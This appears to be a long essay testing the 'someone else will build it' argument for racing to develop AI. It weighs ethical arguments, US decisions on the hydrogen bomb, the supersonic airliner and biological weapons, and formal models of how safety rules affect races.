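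Two years before Glover's paper, Bernard Williams described a harder case. George, an unemployed chemist, hates chemical weapons, but an older colleague tells him that if he turns down a job developing them, it will go to someone who would pursue the work more zealously. Taking the job would make a difference, because the research would go more slowly. George's excuse is "better me than him", which needs different evidence from "it makes no difference", because it works only if he would behave differently in the job from the other candidate.

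The same is true of a country or company that wants to build AI because it would be more careful than its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when many developers can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously, including how they test their safeguards and whether they are willing to hold back a model. A developer that drops those tests to stay ahead loses its reason for thinking it should lead.

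MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, measures a person's impact by comparing it with what a replacement would have done. If a charity doctor would save ten lives a week and the next candidate would save nine, the doctor's impact is one life a week. An engineer who takes a job at a petrochemical company increases emissions only if the company emits more than it would have with a replacement. MacAskill applies this reasoning to some legal but controversial jobs, including work in the arms industry, when the person gives much of the pay to good causes. He does not apply it to hit men or drug dealers.

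Job applicants replace one another because vacancies are limited, but countries in a race often aren't competing for a limited number of places. If the engineer turns down the job, the company hires someone else. If the United States refrained from building a dangerous AI system, Chinese laboratories would not be replacing it, since they were already building their own. An American project therefore adds a second place where an accident or theft can happen. Replacement is more realistic within a country, where investors and engineers can move from a cautious company to its competitor.

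Some supporters of the objection accept that restraint would make a small difference but think it too small to be worth the sacrifice. In *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, Budolfson imagines an asteroid that will certainly destroy the Earth because too few people are willing to go to Kansas and fire ray guns at it. Each person who goes will delay the end by a thousandth of a second, so a million people would delay it by less than 17 minutes. Budolfson thinks nobody has a duty to spend their last days on the trip. He distinguishes a free-rider, who refuses to cooperate when most others do, from someone who merely refuses to be a "sucker" when most others won't cooperate.

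This defence of going ahead applies only when restraint would be a significant burden, so Budolfson does not use it to excuse wasteful pollution that people could easily avoid. A developer also cannot use it to skip a test that is easy to run. The defence still leaves people with a duty to support collective solutions. In another of Budolfson's examples, people caught in a stampede will die if they stop running, but each can press a button that will end the stampede once more than half have pressed theirs. They may keep running, but they must press the button.

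Amodei's position is similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and in November he proposed principles for legislation. Whether this is enough depends on how hard a developer presses for a common rule and how fast it develops AI in the meantime.

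### Replies to the case for racing

Abiri disputes the idea that safety rules put a country at much of a disadvantage. By one measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If leads disappear that quickly, a country gains little by giving up safety to extend one. Abiri also argues that good rules can help companies move faster by making clear what the law requires.

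But rapid copying also supports the objection. If rivals catch up within months, they will probably have the technology soon whatever we do. On the cost of rules, Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. A limit on exhaust fumes is different from a ban on selling a product until an authority approves it, and Peltzman's figures for new drugs suggest that such a ban can be expensive. Abiri's argument is more convincing about release, because removing safeguards from models that could help someone make a biological weapon puts that help within reach of the country's enemies too.

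Arbel and Tokson argue that a rival's progress depends on ours. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will. If so, restraint would also delay the rival, and premises 2 and 4 would be wrong.

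But their example involves a model that OpenAI had put on sale, so it is weaker evidence about models that a developer keeps to itself. They also concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because those depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. Their observation that AI has no finish line is not a reason to reject the position of Prasad and Welch, who agree with it and want the United States to compete anyway.

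The speed of copying weakens one popular thought experiment. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful AI first, in late 2022. That would have alarmed Washington, but American companies might have caught up as quickly as DeepSeek did.

A lasting lead is more likely if AI can improve itself. Arbel and Tokson doubted in May 2026 that this would happen fast enough, because they expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. In September, Amodei wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. This makes diminishing returns a poor assumption on which to base policy, though it does not prove that any lead will last.

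In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly attack the assumption that the important question is who gets AGI first. They argue that a race leaves less time for safety research and makes nuclear war more likely, and that an AI nobody controls is dangerous whichever country built it. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Mateusz makes a similar point with the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States failed to impose its will despite being far stronger than its opponents.

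Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence. Their case is strong against a country that speeds up in the hope of world domination. It is weaker against one that only wants to keep level with a rival, which can accept nearly everything they say about the dangers and still refuse to slow down until it has an agreement. Astral Codex Ten points out that most people who want to pause AI also want the pause to be mutual, and quotes the campaign group Pause AI as asking for a treaty that China signs too.

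### A prediction that can make itself true

Suppose two governments would each prefer that nobody built a certain weapon, but each is convinced that the other will build it regardless, so both start programmes. Each then discovers the other's programme and takes it as proof that its own prediction was right. The predictions were false when the governments made them and became true because the governments believed them. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition".

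Once this has happened, the belief has become true, and a government that stops on its own faces a rival that really is building. The objection is therefore hard to test during a race, because a rival's programme looks much the same whether it began from ambition or from fear. Evidence from before the race is more useful, as are past cases in which one side held back.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. Mateusz cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who criticised the commission for offering no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. China wanted to lead in AI, but Mateusz found that, as of early 2025, it seemed mostly interested in particular applications. An American crash programme could have given China a reason to start its own.

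The idea had already spread widely in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how officials combined rivalry with China and the belief that AGI was close and would give its first builder a lasting advantage. Andreessen noticed how well the argument worked. Mollman (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* that mentioning China changed the tone of his talks with policymakers.

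*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach found that the participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. They told stories about AI's past and future that favoured certain kinds of regulation and made others seem impractical or even anti-American. Leach disputes that the pursuit of ever larger general-purpose models is inevitable, and attributes it to choices made by powerful people at a few companies. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned that regulation might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also recommended licensing the most capable models, so the warning is compatible with supporting approval before release. The transcripts cannot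 show how far the testimony changed senators' votes.

In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called on the industry to slow down. President Trump rejected the idea two days later, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. A columnist agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). But China's commerce ministry condemned Amodei's essay, which had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Because the plan combined slowing American companies with measures to hold China back, the ministry's reaction is weak evidence of how China would respond to restraint alone.

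## Holding back while a rival may go on: the hydrogen bomb, supersonic airliners and biological weapons

Between 1949 and 1971 the United States considered three times whether to give up a technology that a rival might build anyway. It went ahead with the hydrogen bomb, stopped funding a supersonic airliner and renounced biological weapons. Since nobody held back from the hydrogen bomb, the best evidence about restraint in that case is a reconstruction of what might have happened. In the other two cases the United States held back while a rival went on, so we can look at what followed.

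### The advisers' answer in 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Most American atomic scientists had predicted at the end of the war that this would take four or five years, but the test still astonished most officials and members of Congress. The physicist Edward Teller, Atomic Energy Commission member Lewis Strauss and several allies called for an all-out effort to build the "Super", in which an atomic bomb would set off the fusion of hydrogen nuclei. They expected it to be up to 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. They argued that the Soviets were bound to build one eventually, so a country that gave up the weapon was choosing to be a second-class power at best.

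The AEC consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The committee estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). All eight members present nevertheless opposed an all-out effort. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), Fermi reluctantly accepted that the United States would have to build the bomb if the Soviets did.

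Both groups answered the objection that someone else would build the hydrogen bomb. The majority thought it uncertain that the Soviets would have the weapon within a decade. It argued that American work on the weapon would not stop them from building it, and that the United States could answer an attack just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The majority also hoped to set an example, but its argument did not depend on the Soviets following it. Fermi and Rabi relied more on cooperation, and pointed out that instruments could probably detect a foreign test from far away.

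Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, took up this last point in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954 (Bethe, 1989). He argued that nobody could trust such a complicated design without testing it, and that other countries would notice so large an explosion at once. Each side would therefore know without inspections if the other had broken its promise.

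The committee proposed only a narrow restraint. It wanted more atomic bombs, smaller ones for the battlefield, and continued work on "boosters", which are atomic bombs made more efficient by a little fusion fuel. A country that followed this advice would still have been competing hard and would have learnt a good deal about fusion.

Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, later recounted that the president asked his advisers whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and concluded that he had no choice. Their answer settled only the first premise of the objection, that a rival could build the weapon. It left open how soon the Soviets would have it and how well the United States could manage until then with its existing weapons.

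Truman had also committed the country to a bomb that nobody knew how to make. By the summer of 1950, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others had shown that Teller's design would need a very large amount of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different arrangement, in which radiation from an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy case compresses a separate fusion charge at the other. Bethe quotes testimony that the committee would never have opposed the project if this design had been proposed in 1949. The new design worked in November 1952, with an explosion equal to ten million tons (ten megatons) of TNT.

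### What waiting would have meant

The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), he assumed that the Soviets would have carried on despite American restraint, and that the United States would have improved its atomic bombs as the committee wanted.

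In both of York's alternative histories, the Soviets test a bomb in August 1953 that gets part of its energy from fusion, and the Americans detect it and start a crash programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, it would have produced a superbomb, York's word for the new kind of bomb with almost unlimited power, in April 1956. York thought it could have been ready as early as September 1955, because by 1953 the United States had fast computers and results from booster tests, and the programme would have had broader support.

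The two histories differ in when the Soviets test their superbomb. In the "worst plausible" one, they test it in November 1955, as they really did, and in the one York considered most probable, not until 1957 or 1958. York expected the Soviets to take some years longer without the real American test of 1952. That test had shown them that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues to the design.

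| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| Worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | From 2 months ahead to 5 months behind |
| Most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | About 1 to 3 years |

At worst, then, the United States would have lost its three-year lead by waiting and fallen a few months behind. York did not think those months would have mattered, because a country typically needs several years after a first test to build a significant number of weapons, and American factories had more capacity. By commonly cited estimates, the United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union about 200. The Americans had also tested a 500-kiloton atomic bomb in November 1952, which was probably more powerful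 than the Soviet bomb of 1953.

Holding back might have delayed the superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. York considered both more interested in arms agreements than their predecessors. He thought an agreement had much less than an even chance, but would have been valuable enough to justify a small risk.

York's argument works because the rival's progress was visible and the rival needed longer to exploit it than the other side needed to catch up. Under those conditions, a country can wait, watch and respond. If the rival could develop a technology secretly and gain a large advantage from internal use alone, no explosion would warn the other side.

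York says little about how Americans would have reacted to a Soviet hydrogen bomb if the United States had not tested one first. When the Soviet premier, Georgi Malenkov, boasted in August 1953 that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb, Americans were alarmed even though their country had already tested a much larger one. Without that test, Congress and America's allies might have panicked, and the government, under that pressure, might have done something more dangerous than start a crash programme.

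### What the Soviet records show

The physicist German Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb with Andrei Sakharov, reports in *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) that a Soviet government committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's directive. On 26 February 1950 the Council of Ministers ordered work to build one. Physics Today noted when it published Goncharov's account that he relied largely on an archive closed to foreign scholars, so outsiders cannot easily check how far Truman's decision prompted the Soviet one.

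The Soviet effort had already begun several years earlier, after intelligence about American research arrived in 1945, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, by a historian of Soviet physics. In 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a report so elaborate that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American programme, and they added a second team, which included Sakharov. But the Americans had no such programme. The theoretical division at Los Alamos had shrunk to eight scientists in 1946, and it then worked mainly on improving atomic bombs. Soviet leaders were hurrying to match an American effort they had overestimated, and the Americans soon had reason to fear the Soviet one.

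By 1949 an American renunciation could not have undone this. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin from going ahead, and that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and exploited it at the first opportunity. Sakharov had a motive to believe this. *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, in Physics Today, points out that he justified his own work by the danger of an American monopoly. He was also a young theorist who was not present when Stalin made his decisions. But his judgement fits what is known of Stalin, and it counts heavily against the hope that the Soviets would have followed an American example.

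It counts much less against York, who had assumed that the Soviets would continue. To refute him, a critic would have to explain what the Soviets could have done with a five-month lead and a tenth as many bombs as the United States. Stalin died in March 1953, before either country had a superbomb that an aircraft could carry.

York's expectation of a long Soviet delay is more doubtful. Hirsch and Mathews supported it in a 1990 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, arguing that fallout from the American test might have revealed that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of the test, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain.

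Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, conclude from declassified documents that the Soviets found the design without American secrets. Even after their own bomb worked, Soviet physicists were unsure whether the American ones used the same principle. The first known Soviet record of the idea is a January 1954 memo that proposed using an atomic bomb to compress a version of the weapon tested the year before, because ordinary explosives could not compress it enough. Physicists who had spent years on that problem could have reached this solution without a hint from abroad.

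No known document covers the months in early 1954 when the idea took shape, so the evidence does not settle where it came from. Veterans and historians have proposed several explanations. Goncharov thought that the huge American test of 1 March 1954 prompted the Soviets to return to Fuchs's old report, while a former American weapons designer suspected another spy. If the Soviets needed no prompting, York's worst plausible case is also the most likely, and American restraint would have delayed them very little.

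Wellerstein and Geist also show that the Soviet bomb of 1953 was more useful than York implied. Aircraft could drop it, and by August 1955 the Soviets had a larger version ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. In York's alternative world, that version might have been more than three times as powerful as the largest American bomb. But it needed about four times as much nuclear explosive as the two-stage design, so the Soviets could not have built many.

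So American restraint would probably not have prevented the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but it would probably not have been ruinous either. The government also had options between renouncing the weapon and rushing to build it. Bethe suggested that it could have funded more theoretical work while putting off major work on hardware. In 1952 a State Department panel under Oppenheimer urged the government not to carry out the first test. Stopping before the test would have let the country keep most of what it had learnt without showing the Soviets that a ten-megaton explosion was possible.

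### The airliner that Congress would not pay for

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde. In June 1963, President Kennedy committed the United States to building one too, and the Soviet Union was developing the Tupolev Tu-144. The cost was too great for any private manufacturer, so governments had to provide most of the money.

American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet* describes how the Americans planned to let the Europeans make the first sales, then win back the market with a more capable aircraft that flew at three times the speed of sound. Boeing won the competition in 1966 with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but dropped it 22 months later because the aircraft would have been too heavy to carry a profitable load. After that, Boeing's airliner could not enter service before 1978. Its rival was due in 1972, and 16 airlines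 had options to buy 74 Concordes.

The objection looked strong because America's rivals were well ahead in building supersonic airliners and airlines seemed to want them. Supporters of the American project warned that ending it would harm the balance of trade and the country's technological leadership. Environmental campaigners criticised the aircraft's sonic boom and fuel consumption. On 18 March 1971 the House of Representatives voted by 215 to 204 to end the funding, and six days later the Senate voted by 51 to 46 against restoring it. Senator Barry Goldwater predicted that within ten years the United States would no longer lead the world in building airframes.

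In 1973 Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde. It carried about 100 passengers and burned three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as Boeing's 747. Oil prices rose sharply that autumn. Concorde's sonic boom also kept it from flying at full speed over land. Only the British and French state airlines bought it. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* reports that the two countries built 20 aircraft and spent at least $3.5 billion developing them.

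The Soviet airliner did worse than Concorde. It first flew two months earlier, apparently with the help of stolen blueprints, but one broke up at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing 14 people. Passenger service began in November 1977 and lasted less than a year. Meanwhile, Boeing sold airlines all over the world the 747, which it had started as a stopgap until supersonic aircraft arrived.

American manufacturers were still in the lead when Goldwater's ten years ended. The European company Airbus overtook Boeing in annual deliveries in 2003, and Invention & Technology credits Concorde with teaching Europeans to build aircraft together, so the losing project may have had a valuable by-product. But Airbus won its customers with ordinary subsonic jets, which the Americans had never stopped building, and a supersonic Boeing would hardly have prevented that.

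The American supersonic airliner is a weak test of restraint. Congress refused to subsidise a doubtful product, and Boeing was still free to build it with private money, so the case doesn't show what a country loses by holding back from a technology that works. It is better evidence that forecasts of lost leadership can sound convincing even when the lead is worth very little. Congress was also partly lucky, because nobody voting in 1971 knew how much oil prices would rise over the next three years.

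### Biological weapons

Nixon's decision on biological weapons is a closer test, because the United States gave up something it already had. The army had been developing these weapons since the Second World War, and its trials over the Pacific in the 1960s showed that aircraft could spread live germs over very large areas. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the country would renounce biological weapons, whatever others did, and limit its research to defence. He extended the ban to toxins the following February, and by 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks.

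Nixon's advisers had reasons to think the United States would lose little by giving up biological weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and their effects depend on wind and sunlight. The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied the White House, added that biological weapons might be cheap, so perfecting them would show poorer countries how to threaten the United States. A powerful country has little reason to develop a weapon that would make weaker countries its equals, though it may gain from a race to build something that only it can afford.

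In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The convention set a common rule but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to make civilian drugs and vaccines. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how scientists tried to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments began to understand its scale only in 1989, when Vladimir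 Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

A large clue had appeared ten years earlier, in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in the 1980s Meselson found that explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible, and Meselson led a team that investigated in the city. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, the team identified at least 66 deaths. These Soviet citizens were the first people known to have died from the secret programme's work on anthrax. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day, and the team estimated that less than a gram of spores might have been enough to cause the outbreak.

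The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme despite American restraint and a treaty. Soviet officials may never have believed that the United States was holding back. The historian Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that American intelligence had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that a secret American programme was continuing. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating. But it is hard to know how much this suspicion affected the decision to expand, since Soviet scientists and officers also wanted the programme for their own reasons.

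It is hard to identify any military disadvantage to the United States. There is no sign that the Soviets used these weapons against it or gained anything by threatening to, and a government cannot easily threaten others with a weapon it denies having. The more serious disadvantage was a loss of knowledge, since without an offensive programme the country may have had fewer specialists who could recognise a hidden one. Its civilians were also poorly protected against a biological attack. Protecting them required vaccines, detectors and better intelligence rather than more American germ weapons, and Nixon's policy allowed all three.

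Restraint lowered the United States' own risk of an accident like the one in Sverdlovsk and left less dangerous material to steal. Defensive research still carries some of those risks. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from the army's defensive laboratory, although a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it. The convention also gave Western governments a legal basis for pressing Moscow to close its programme. It is uncertain whether American restraint discouraged other countries. Iraq and South Africa started programmes anyway, and nobody can count the countries that might otherwise have done so.

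### How decisive each technology was

| Technology | Did a rival build it? | What the United States had instead | Likely cost of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | Yes, before Congress voted | Subsonic jets | None that is visible |
| Biological weapons | Yes, in secret | Nuclear weapons and defensive research | Surprise, perhaps weaker defences |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes, and almost certainly would have anyway | A large stock of atomic bombs | At worst, the three-year lead |

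A country loses more by holding back when the technology has more military value, but the loss was never ruinous in these cases, because the United States always had something else that did much of the same job. Astral Codex Ten's point that nuclear weapons had no slightly worse version to fall back on is true of the first atomic bomb, but less true of the step from a 500-kiloton atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. York's argument would fail for a country with no nuclear weapons whose enemy was about to build them, since it could not deter an attack while it caught up. Whether a technology is decisive therefore depends on what the country holding back already has and how quickly it could respond.

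These three cases are also a biased sample. Governments most easily renounce technologies they do not much want. Nixon thought biological weapons added little to his arsenal, and Congress doubted that the airliner would make money. The United States did not renounce the hydrogen bomb, the only one of the three that its leaders thought they could not do without. A list of successful renunciations will therefore make restraint look easier than it would be for a technology that a government values highly.

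Supporters of racing can also choose cases that suit them. Their best example is the atomic bomb, which the United States built because it feared Germany would build one first. But Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, and Allied investigators only learned in late 1944 how little it had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos because his reason for joining was gone, but almost all the other scientists stayed.

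## What formal models of races say about safety rules

There have been only a handful of races like these, and they differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of a safety rule. A formal model describes a race in a few equations, so modelers can change who has to obey a rule and keep everything else the same. But they have to assume how rivals behave and where the danger comes from, and their results are only as reliable as those assumptions.

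### A race decided by capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, proposed the model that many later ones start from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

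A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a rival whose AI causes no disaster gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. The rival would then win and expect a payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile when

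*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to win with as much safety as possible, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity would double the leader's safety to 0.4.

The paper also gives formulas for the average risk when nobody knows how large the lead will be. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and enmity is 1, the risk averages 83 per cent for two teams and 92 per cent for five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. In the same two-team race, the risk is only 75 per cent if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. But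 when a small lead does not decide who wins, publishing capabilities can reduce the risk, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less.

### A rule for one team or for both

Armstrong and colleagues did not study safety rules, but a rule is easy to add to their model as a minimum level of safety for every team. The figures in this table are calculated from their payoffs, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, and do not appear in the paper.

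| Rule | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | Leader | 80% |
| Leader must keep at least 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Rival | 90% |
| Leader must keep at least 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Rival | 60% |
| Both must keep at least 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Leader | 20% |

If only the leader has to keep its safety at 0.3 or more, the rival can win with safety just under 0.1, and the leader is not allowed to respond by lowering its own. The rule makes the leader lose and disaster more likely, as people who say "someone else will build it" predict. A milder minimum of 0.21 for the leader alone would be worse still, because the rival would win with almost no precautions and the risk of disaster would be 99 per cent.

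A strict rule for the leader, by contrast, reduces the risk. If the leader must keep safety at 0.6, it is so slow that the rival can win with safety at 0.4, and the risk falls to 60 per cent. In this example, a one-sided minimum increases the risk if it is between 0.2 and 0.4 and reduces it if it is higher. The leader still has no reason to accept the strict rule, because it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster. But a third country that doesn't care who wins would be better off, since the chance of avoiding a disaster doubles from 20 to 40 per cent.

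When both teams must keep a safety level of at least 0.6, the rival cannot drop below that to overtake the leader, so the leader can go up to 0.8 and still finish first. A rule that bound only the rival would have the same result. In the model, the common rule raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.8, so a leading country can have a selfish interest in such a rule.

The rival gains nothing from the common rule at this level of enmity, because it loses the race and gets 0 either way. If enmity were 0.5, the common rule would double the rival's payoff from 0.2 to 0.4. A leader can also share other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees to give up one kind of technology, a pact that Stafford and Trager (2022) model in *The IAEA Solution*.

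In this model, unilateral restraint can therefore be worse than no restraint when the lead is small and a disaster would harm everybody. The model does not support the claim that restraint is always useless, and it gives people who accept the objection a strong reason to want a common rule.

It also has no stage between building the AI and releasing it. Every precaution slows the developer down, and the disaster follows as soon as somebody wins. The table therefore applies to rules that slow development, such as a limit on training, but not to a test of the finished model that doesn't change the order in which developers finish.

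### What changes the rival's choice

In this model, the leader's safety depends on how much the rival would mind losing, and policy can change that. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) considers firms that promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. If each firm pledged half of the prize to causes that both valued as highly as their own profits, losing would be half as bad. In the example above, the leader could then keep its safety at 0.4 instead of 0.2. If the firms valued the donations at half as much as profits, it could keep 0.3.

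The promise has to be believable, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such large profits might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money. They think firms would still have a strong incentive to find a credible way to commit, because everyone expects to gain from it in many of the cases the paper examines. They model the prize as divisible, which is reasonable for profits but less so for military superiority.

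A rival may also decline to overtake for its own reasons. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model when states will use a technology before they have learnt how to reduce its risks. If the competitors are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. It may gamble while still behind if the two are highly adversarial and it is fairly capable. A country well ahead of its rivals can therefore take longer over safety than the simpler model would suggest.

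The number of firms matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A company's decision to race therefore doesn't show that it expects the result to be good, even for itself.

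Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk once it arrives, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A government that subsidises its companies so that they can afford both speed and safety may therefore reduce that risk in one market and increase it in another.

### Rivals that can respond

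In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so neither can reward the other for holding back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other as they race. Each firm keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good. Every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but existing technology is safe to keep using. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does.

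Suppose another month of work would permanently increase a firm's profits by 3 per cent if its rival made no further progress. The firm should continue while the month's risk of disaster is 2 per cent, but not once the risk exceeds 3 per cent. At that point, if one firm stops, the other sees this, makes the same calculation and stops too. Each firm knows this, so neither goes further in any equilibrium (an outcome in which no firm could do better by changing only its own plan). In this situation, the objection's fourth premise, that our restraint will not change the rival's behaviour, is false.

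The result holds only if each firm notices immediately when the other stops and trusts the other to be sensible. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. For the case where each firm would prefer to stop at once if the other did, Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens if each suspects that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, the chance that two sensible firms race for ever becomes very small.

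Better monitoring does not always help. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can lead each firm to let the other stop first, because each now loses little by waiting for confirmation. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

Companies can also slow down without stopping for good, as the call to pace the frontier proposes. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) adds a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. The threshold rises at a steady speed *g*, while each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1. In the model, there is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. The firms can race at full speed or pace, advancing together at speed *g*.

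A firm's profits grow at the rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at the rate β as its rival's does. Racing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by only (1 − *g*)(α − β), because each firm's progress partly cancels the other's. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more profit growth, (1 − *g*)α. The first number separates mild risks from moderate ones, and the second separates moderate risks from severe ones. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

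| Hazard while racing | Patterns that are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing |

The hazard is the constant rate of disasters at which racing would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the changing risk the firm faces.

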